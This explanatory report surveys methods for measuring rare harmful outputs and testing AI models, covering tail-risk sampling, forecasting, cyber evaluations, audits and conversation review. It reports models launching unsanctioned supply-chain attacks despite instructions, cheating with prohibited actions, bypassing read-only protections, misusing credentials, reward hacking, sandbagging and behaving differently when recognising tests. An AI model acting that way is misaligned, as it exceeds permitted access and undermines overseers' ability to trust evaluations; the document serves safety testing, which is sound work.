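Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a tester misses by taking one answer per query. They used 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a standard set of queries that a safe model should refuse, such as a request for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the queries used a jailbreak, a trick for getting around safety training.

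Each of five open models first gave one "greedy" answer to each query, always choosing the most probable token. It then gave 10,000 more answers to each query, choosing tokens at random according to its own probabilities. A small language model acted as an automated judge and scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table shows the share of queries with at least one harmful answer.

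| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of queries with a harmful answer rose from five to about 230. A query can be included in this count even if the model rarely answers it harmfully. For example, a query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. In a separate test with 100 of the queries, only 11 produced a harmful answer from this model within 100 tries, so most of the 230 probably have elicitation probabilities well below 1%.

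The number of answers per query also affected which model looked safer. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 it gave them to more. A developer who compared the two models on one answer per query could choose the one that causes more harm when users ask repeatedly.

These percentages do not give the rate of harmful answers in a real service, because every query in the set is a harmful request. If 1 in 1,000 of a service's queries were harmful requests like these, with an average elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, they would produce one harmful answer per million queries. The answers also vary in severity. One that scored 0.75, about making a fake passport, began with a warning that this is illegal and then described the general steps.

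### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million answers sampled from the original model for a single query. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed. Their proposal distribution is a version of the same model altered to give harmful answers more often. They made it by comparing the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on harmful and harmless requests, then partly removing the difference that leads it to refuse.

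Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the less safe version are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely there as under the original model. Each then has a weight of 0.001, and the estimated elicitation probability is

50 × 0.001 / 500 = 1 in 10,000

With 500 plain answers, the tester would have had only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answer.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between the two versions of the model compound. If the original is 5% more likely than the other version to produce each token, a 200-token answer has a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Such an answer could dominate the estimate, as one draw did in Owen's simulation of a software project.

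Angell and colleagues limit the weights in two ways. The less safe version writes only the beginning of the answer, and the original model writes the rest, so the later tokens do not affect the weight. This probably works because a model usually begins a refusal in its first few words. The researchers can also mix the two versions' probabilities at each early token. If the original model contributes half of the mixture, no token can multiply the weight by more than 2. With ten such tokens, the weight cannot exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

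To choose how much to weaken the refusals, how much to mix and when to switch, the researchers generated trial answers to a tenth of the queries under many settings. They reweighted these answers to predict which setting would come closest to the ideal proposal, which produces only harmful answers, and then used that setting for every query.

The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), each tested with 20 harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when the behaviour was rare.

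The comparison is less convincing for the lowest probabilities. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 plain answers per query. If only one is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the elicitation probability runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. They also left out queries with no harmful answers among the 10,000. For one query to Phi-4, the method gave an elicitation probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible number of plain answers.

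### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues then asked Grok-3, another language model, to reword the queries without changing their meaning. It produced 25 versions of each of 309 queries and refused to reword the other four, which concerned biological risks. Some of the new wordings changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, even though they were not designed to get around safety training.

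Phi-4 had an estimated elicitation probability of about one in a million when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimate was 19% when the question was how such beliefs could be "most potently spread". Plain sampling confirmed that wording matters. With 100 answers sampled per query, using the wording with the highest estimate raised the share of 100 queries that produced a harmful answer from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B.

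An elicitation probability therefore describes one exact wording. To predict what will happen with new queries, a tester needs to know how elicitation probabilities vary across queries. If a share F of tested queries have elicitation probabilities no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

If 99.9% of tested queries are at or below the threshold, for instance, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries is above it. Using 30% of the reworded queries, Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because they split the queries at random, so nearly every original question must have had versions in both parts. The formula also cannot predict how often new queries will exceed the highest elicitation probability in the test set.

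### Forecasting a larger deployment

Jones and colleagues developed a method for predicting those higher values. They rank the tested queries by elicitation probability and look at how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. It serves as a forecast of the highest value among n queries. The method assumes that, for large n, the negative logarithm of Q(n) follows a power law:

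−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Taking logarithms again gives a straight line:

ln(−ln Q(n)) = ln C − k × ln n

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger n. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by two-thirds.

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
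|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the second value in the table were 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1 in 60 to 1 in 160.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three standard forms, one of which, the Gumbel distribution, produces this line. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with other regularities in language models that the Gumbel form is plausible here. They do not prove it, so the main evidence for the method is its results.

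They tested it on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries intended to elicit the information. In most tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would give one particular sentence containing the information. This takes far less computing than sampling answers, but it misses every other way of expressing the same information.

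The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, although the probabilities themselves were mostly tiny.

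A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the tested queries, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the highest values. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. A forecast can be wrong even if the fitted line is correct, since the worst of 90,000 queries depends partly on chance.

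Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 and are answered once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Forecasts of this total risk based on 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In a smaller test that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 for the assumption that the highest value in the test would not increase. When no tested query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The key term is a crude measure, though, because a refusal that mentioned it would also count as harmful.

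Forecasts can also help divide a testing budget. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who can generate queries with an expensive model, or 10 to 100 times as many with a cheap one. The expensive model's queries may be more effective, but the cheap model offers more chances of a very effective one. Choosing by forecast identified the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

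Apart from calculations that reused the same queries, these tests used at most 100,000 queries per substance or type of behaviour. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line across six orders of magnitude, but the longest extension in the forecasts of the highest value covered just under three.

### One-in-a-billion outputs in small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, introduced the problem of estimating such low probabilities in language models, following similar work on image recognition. They studied the other source of rarity, unusual inputs. Their models always chose the most probable next token, so the same input always gave the same output. They estimated how often a random input would make the model choose a particular token.

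The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton generated about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight categories, such as strings of English words or pieces of computer code. From the results, they selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 model runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

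Two methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the model more likely to choose the rare token, drew more of those inputs, and reweighted the results. Two other methods used the model's activations just before it chose a token and extrapolated to activations that would produce the rare one. The better of these two split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs. With 65,000 activations, this gives more than four billion combinations, but the method assumes the two parts are independent.

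Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by recombination. The fourth method was hardly better than guessing the same probability for every token. But importance sampling requires finding at least one input that produces the rare output, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but one can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random. They therefore remain interested in extrapolation despite its weaker results.

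Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticize how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often produced estimates of zero, for which the scoring formula is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that allows estimates of zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

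They also introduce a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with many activations and scores each by how close the model is to choosing the rare token. The method discards the lowest-scoring activations, copies the others, and varies the copies at random without letting them fall below the current score. It repeats this until the activations produce the token. If half the activations survive each stage and the process takes 30 stages, the estimated probability is

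(1/2)³⁰ ≈ 1 in a billion

Parulekar and Liu tested this on the same models and kinds of input. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method had the best score for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. A tester worried about a catastrophic failure might prefer overestimates, but the bias was largest for the rarest tokens, where it could cause many false alarms.

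The true probabilities in this test are also uncertain. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of 48%. The new method generates activations directly, and there may be no text that would produce them. Nobody has yet shown that it works on models of modern size, on realistic queries or on harmful behaviour that takes more than one token to express.

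### Redirecting effort during an answer

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also works in stages but uses the original model to write complete answers. The method pauses many answers partway through and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. The grouping can use the model's internal activations, which may indicate early whether the finished answer will be safe. The method then copies answers in small, promising groups, drops some from large groups and adjusts the answers' weights to compensate.

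Suppose the model has started 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After a few words, 990 look like refusals and ten do not. The method continues with 500 answers from each group. The 500 refusals share their group's total weight of 0.99, and the other 500 share a weight of 0.01, or 0.00002 each. If 25 of those 500 turn out harmful and none of the refusals do, the estimated elicitation probability is

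25 × 0.00002 = 0.05%

Plain sampling with 1,000 answers would have found half a harmful answer on average.

The estimate is unbiased however the method sorts the answers, but poor sorting makes it less precise. A harmful answer that began like a refusal would count about 100 times as much as one from the other group. The 500 promising answers also provide less information than 500 independent ones would, because they all continue from the same ten beginnings.

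Liu and colleagues tested the method on small models and large modern ones. They report that it was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on several safety-related tasks, including one that measured how often a model wrote a toxic story. The method also lets testers reuse the same answers if they change the definition of harm, because the original model wrote all of them. In importance sampling, by contrast, a proposal designed to produce one kind of harm may rarely produce another.

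### Conditions for a reliable estimate

Most of these methods require more access than an ordinary user has. Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights (its learned parameters) to make the less safe version, and the probability of every token under both versions. The developer of a closed model has both, but an outside tester who can only send queries and read answers is limited to plain sampling. Such a tester could still use Jones and colleagues' forecasting method, but would have to sample many answers to each query.

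Long outputs are harder to reweight. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the weight must account for that reasoning as well as the answer. In a conversation, it must account for every turn, and the tester needs a simulated user to write the replies. Angell and colleagues describe extensions to both cases but tested only single answers from models that do not reason first.

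A second condition is that the test queries resemble those in real use. The question about xenophobia had an elicitation probability of about one in a million in its original wording and 19% in the other. If only 1 in 200,000 people asking it used the second wording, they would receive about as many harmful answers as everyone else combined. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they suggest building the test from past usage. That would help with ordinary users but not with attackers who change their queries after each failure. An attacker can also repeat a query until one of the answers is harmful.

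Importance sampling also requires a proposal that produces the same kinds of failure as the original model. Weakening refusals makes a model comply openly more often, but it may do little to reveal failures with other causes, such as harmful advice given because the model did not recognize a question as dangerous. Mixing the original model into the proposal makes such answers possible, but they may still be too rare to appear in the sample. The estimate would then be too low, and nothing in the sample would show the error, as when the adaptive method in Owen's example missed one of two regions.

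The judge must also have a false-positive rate well below the rate of harmful answers. If a model never gave a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flagged 1 answer in 10,000, then 63% of queries would still appear to have at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes but do not report a false-positive rate for theirs. False positives alone probably do not explain their main result, because the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of queries for Olmo-3-7B. If the judge is equally reliable on Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, false positives can account for at most about 18 of the 74 percentage points. But the two models may word their refusals differently, and the judge may make more errors on one style.

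False positives can distort the estimate even more in importance sampling. A harmful answer from the less safe version usually has a small weight, while a refusal, which the original model is more likely to give, has a large one. Suppose the true elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tester draws 1,000 answers. The weights of the harmful answers should add up to about 0.1. If the judge wrongly flags a single refusal with a weight of 2, the total becomes 2.1 and the estimate is 21 times too high. People can catch such errors by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights first, since a few of them may account for most of the estimate.

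## Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

A model that seldom gives harmful answers may still be able to break into a company's network. Developers therefore test models before release for dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model can do at its best. They also test for harmful tendencies, such as attacking systems that the model's instructions put off limits.

One verified success is enough to show that a model has a capability, because a capability is a property of the model, just as one infected farm is enough to show that a country has a disease. Measuring a tendency takes repeated runs in many situations, because a tendency is a rate.

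The detection formula can serve both purposes if the unit is one model run, but any rate then describes only the kinds of task the testers wrote. The comparison with farms does not hold because runs of one model with the same tools tend to fail for the same reason, whereas an error in one farm's blood test usually does not affect the next farm's.

### An attack that succeeds three times in ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

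If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, a tester who makes only one attempt will see no complete attack 70% of the time. Nine attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. But if the 30% estimate comes from three successes in ten attempts, it is compatible with a true rate from 6.7% to 65%. At 6.7%, the tester would need 44 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

An attacker can also try nine times, so a success rate of 30% is not much of an obstacle. Failed attempts might raise an alarm in a real company, but AISI's simulation had no active defenders.

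Failed attempts are more informative if the tester records how far the model got. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 but never completed the attack. A tester who counted only complete attacks could not have distinguished Opus 4.6 from a model that failed at the first step.

Successes need checking too, because a model can reach the goal by cheating, which AISI defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to complete the task. For example, if a model finds the answer on a badly configured server, its success doesn't show that it can break the encryption protecting that answer. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

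Even when a model succeeds without cheating, the result may show less than the tester intended. AISI's later test, Zero Energy, is a simulated network with stronger defences and no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs put the success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. However, a configuration error let both models reach internal systems from the start, so the runs show that the models can take over such a network from inside, but not that they can get in.

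### When every attempt fails

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A failure can mean that the model lacks the capability, or that the testers did not bring it out, which is called elicitation. Elicitation requires good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing power, and better elicitation makes the test more sensitive. AISI noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve results on Zero Energy, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

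In the 32-step attack, AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. The model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to the industrial equipment, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking such equipment. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Mythos later solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

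Vets can make up for a poor test by visiting more farms. More runs do not make up for poor elicitation, because the same weakness affects all of them. Suppose a set-up has probability s of bringing out a capability at all, and each run then succeeds with probability e. If the model has the capability, the chance that n runs all fail is

(1 − s) + s × (1 − e)^n

The table uses s = 60% and e = 30%, and assumes that different set-ups fail independently.

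| Test | Chance of missing the capability |
|---|---|
| One set-up, 10 runs | 42% |
| One set-up, 100 runs | 40% |
| Five set-ups, 2 runs each | 16% |
| Five set-ups, 20 runs each | 1% |

Ten runs spread over five set-ups are better than 100 runs of one. If a tester thought before testing that the model was 50% likely to have the capability, 100 failures with one set-up should lower that estimate only to 29%, while 100 failures spread over five set-ups should lower it to 1%.

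The last figure is too optimistic if one team designs all five set-ups and overlooks the same trick each time. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, might fail in every set-up. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Nobody can observe s directly, so a claim that a model lacks a capability depends on judging how hard the testers tried.

### Measuring a tendency

In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the live internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use.

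AISI then built a test for this behaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each run five times. The model faces a hard cybersecurity challenge after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other language models simulate everything outside the tested model, so it cannot harm anyone. The researchers also switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks.

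GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). At those rates, a tester needs 9 runs of Astra and 47 of Sol for a 95% chance of seeing an attack from each. A tester who ran each model once would have a 66% chance of seeing no attack.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models on the same evaluation. An attack counts here if the model tried to deliver the malicious code. The last column is calculated from the reported rates.

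| Model | Runs | Runs with an attack | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 42 |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 299 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | about 900 |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | probably over 300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | probably over 500 |

The results for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 differ by only one run, so they do not show that Opus 5.5 is safer. By the rule of three, zero attacks in 300 runs is compatible with an attack rate of up to 1%, and the limit is higher if runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome.

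A low attack rate can also reflect a lack of ability. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, the main explanation in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account. More skilled models with the same inclination would attack more often. Opus 4.8 also reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

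Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool responses were fabricated, which may have made it more willing to attack. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it respects the limits people set) in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognizing tests.

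The rate also depends on the instructions. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most misbehaviour in early testing, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. Souly and colleagues then added one sentence telling the model that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and it completed an attack in 4 of 49 runs.

### Repeats and variety

The figure of nine runs for GPT-6 Astra depends on each run using a new scenario drawn from the same mix. If, in the extreme case, 29.2% of scenarios always led to an attack and the rest never did, nine runs of one scenario would have a 29.2% chance of revealing the behaviour. One run of each of nine scenarios would have a 95% chance.

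Runs of the same task are correlated, like cows from the same herd, so the design effect applies. For 20 tasks run 50 times each, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 25.5. The 1,000 runs therefore provide as much information as 1,000/25.5, or about 39, independent runs. The table assumes the same correlation throughout.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
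|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 167 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last column cannot exceed 20/0.5, or 40, however often the tester repeats the 20 tasks. If AISI's 100 scenarios had this correlation, the standard error of the 29.2% rate would be 3.5 percentage points instead of 2.0. The correlation matters when the tester wants to learn about similar, untested tasks. More repeats do give a more precise answer for the 20 tasks themselves.

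Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the July incident, running each model 225 times from edited versions of its record. Even with 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25. These runs provide strong evidence about that incident but little about other situations, which the 100 scenarios cover better.

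The best number of repeats depends on what a new task costs. If creating a task costs C and running it once costs c, a standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of runs per task, b, that measures the overall rate most precisely for the money:

b = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, a task that costs 25 times as much to build as to run once should get five runs, and a task that costs no more to build than to run once should get one. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so it makes sense to do many runs on a few such networks. But AISI generated its supply-chain scenarios automatically, so running 500 scenarios once each might have measured the overall rate better than running 100 scenarios five times each. Using the formula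 to plan safety tests is a proposal, not a documented practice.

AISI has a tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where results are uncertain and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough. Such stopping rules need care when the behaviour is rare, because ten runs without an attack look stable but are compatible with an attack rate of up to 26%.

### Dividing effort among threats

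AISI's published work in 2026 covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, influence on people, and misbehaviour by the models themselves. For cybersecurity, AISI combines cheap and expensive tests. It has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, as well as simulated networks and tests of safeguards. It runs recent models five times on each narrow task. Starting with the narrow tasks fits the probability-per-cost rule, because a model that fails beginner tasks is unlikely to take over a network.

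Screening tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI expects simulated networks without defences to stop distinguishing between the strongest models. It built Zero Energy with help from the security company SpecterOps.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" capabilities. "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. As in a survey to prove freedom from disease, the burden of proof is on whoever claims that something is absent.

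In further investigation, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded from these attacks that the model met the critical threshold. Further successes could not change that rating, so the remaining questions were about safeguards and the model's own behaviour. OpenAI retested Astra with jailbreaks found in earlier testing and used automated attackers to look for new ones.

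A developer could extend the probability-per-cost rule to whole threat areas. It would multiply the chance that a test changes a decision by the harm a wrong decision would do, then divide by the test's cost. Another cyber test of a model already rated critical would score zero for the rating decision. An expensive biology test with a 5% chance of revealing an unknown capability might justify spending much of the remaining budget. This too is a proposal, and the probabilities would be largely guesses.

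### Audits that steer a model

Writing every scenario by hand is slow, so evaluators increasingly use a language model to write them. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model creates a scenario and simulates the user and the computer systems. The tested model responds, and a judge model scores the conversation. AISI ran its supply-chain scenarios through an internal version of Petri. This was a targeted search because the instructions for writing the scenarios described situations likely to produce the behaviour.

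Invented situations can look artificial. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) instead start from records of real programming sessions. They cut each session partway through and let the auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, steering it toward a chosen temptation. They ran 900 audits, testing three models on 100 sessions with three temptations. A judge comparing transcripts with other real sessions picked the audits as more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits invented from scratch.

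The temptation mattered far more than the model.

| Situation | Behaviour counted | Share of audits, across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's password or access key is nearby | Using it | 1–6% |
| The user only asks questions | Changing files anyway | 6–31% |
| A file that needs editing is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87–94% |

Each of the three models had the highest rate in a different situation, so which one ranks worst depends on how often each situation arises. An explicit rule against changing read-only files stopped two of the models entirely, but Kimi K3 still got around the protection in 13 of 100 audits.

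The comparison of realism also shows that repeated audits of the same session can add little information. It used 90 audits of ten sessions, and 92% of the variation in scores was between sessions. If that share is treated as the correlation between audits of the same session, the 90 audits provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. Lim and Neo therefore calculated their confidence interval from the ten sessions rather than the 90 audits.

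An auditor can also fail to tempt the tested model. In some of the audits about a colleague's credentials, the model never ran a command that would have revealed them. If that happened in half the audits, a measured misuse rate of 6% would mean that the model misused the credentials in 12% of the audits where it saw them.

An audit's result can depend heavily on what the auditor has read. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to study three behaviours with four pairings of auditor and tested model, with 20 audits for almost every combination. One behaviour was reward hacking, in which a model uses an unintended workaround to complete an impossible programming task. Judges scored it from 1 to 10.

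Giving the auditor an existing codebase as inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Giving it records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark raised scores in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The records themselves apparently contributed little, because the abstract of the benchmark's paper produced most of the same increase. There was no consistent effect on the other two behaviours, and the increase disappeared when the researchers framed reward hacking differently. The tested models were the same throughout, so the changes in scores came from the audits.

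### From an audit to a frequency

An audit that produces a behaviour shows that it can happen and provides an example to study. To estimate how often it happens in use, a developer also needs to know how often the situation arises:

frequency in use = frequency of the situation × rate of the behaviour in that situation

Suppose 1 in 1,000 programming sessions gives the model access to a colleague's credentials, and the model misuses them in 6% of those sessions, or 6 of every 100,000 sessions overall. A continuation audit estimates only the 6%, because the auditor creates the situation every time. The same applies to AISI's tests in which a model takes over work where sabotage has already begun. AISI reports that Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, but this does not measure how often it would start sabotage itself.

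Importance sampling can correct for an unusual choice of inputs only when the tester knows how likely each input was, both in the test and in normal use. When the auditor improvises, the tester usually knows neither. The audits are therefore closer to a search where problems are most likely than to a stratified survey, and testers cannot reweight the results to estimate an overall rate.

Targeted and ordinary tasks can rank two models in opposite orders. OpenAI simulated its models' behaviour on 54,218 of its own ordinary programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In AISI's targeted scenarios, however, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol.

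Both results can be correct. If a flag and a supply-chain attack were equally serious, Astra would misbehave more often than Sol overall once about 1 in 320 of its tasks resembled AISI's scenarios. A supply-chain attack is probably worse than most flags, which would lower that threshold, but OpenAI's safeguards, which AISI had switched off, would raise it.

Targeted audits also tend to find variants of known problems. AISI based its scenarios on earlier incidents, much as the researchers in Samoa searched around known infections. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide but says that finding entirely new kinds of failure remains an open problem. One proposal is to reserve a share of audits for sessions drawn at random from ordinary work, which the auditor would continue without steering toward any particular behaviour. These audits would seldom find anything,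 and a judge looking only for known kinds of misbehaviour could still miss a new one.

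## Reviewing transcripts and traffic for misuse and misbehaviour

Auditors create the situations they test, so a company has to examine real conversations to learn what happens in real use. A large service handles far more conversations than people can read. Usually, a classifier that needs little compute scores every conversation, and people or a stronger model examine a small share of them, mostly those with high scores.

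Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that began in May 2026, when the company's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. A review found that the work would take place at a military institute, and further investigation uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude, Anthropic's model.

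### One million conversations

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, and 100 of them are bad, meaning they contain misuse by the user or misbehaviour by the model. A classifier flags 10,000 conversations, including 80 of the bad ones, so its test sensitivity is 80% and its false-positive rate is about 1%. The company can review 1,000 conversations, and we assume for now that its reviewers never make mistakes.

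| Conversations reviewed | Bad ones found on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drawn from all | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 flagged | 8.0 | 99.98% |
| 800 flagged, 200 unflagged | 6.4 | 99.87% |

Moving 200 reviews from flagged to unflagged conversations barely lowers the chance of finding at least one bad conversation, but it reduces the number found by a fifth. That reduction matters if each bad conversation comes from a different offender, as with weapons in passengers' bags.

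In return, the company learns a little about the 990,000 conversations that the classifier passed. If all 200 reviews are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5%, or about 15,000 bad conversations, although the true number is 20. Lowering the limit to 100 would take about 30,000 clean reviews, 30 times the whole budget. Even then, the reviewers would have a 45% chance of finding one of the 20, which would raise the limit to about 160.

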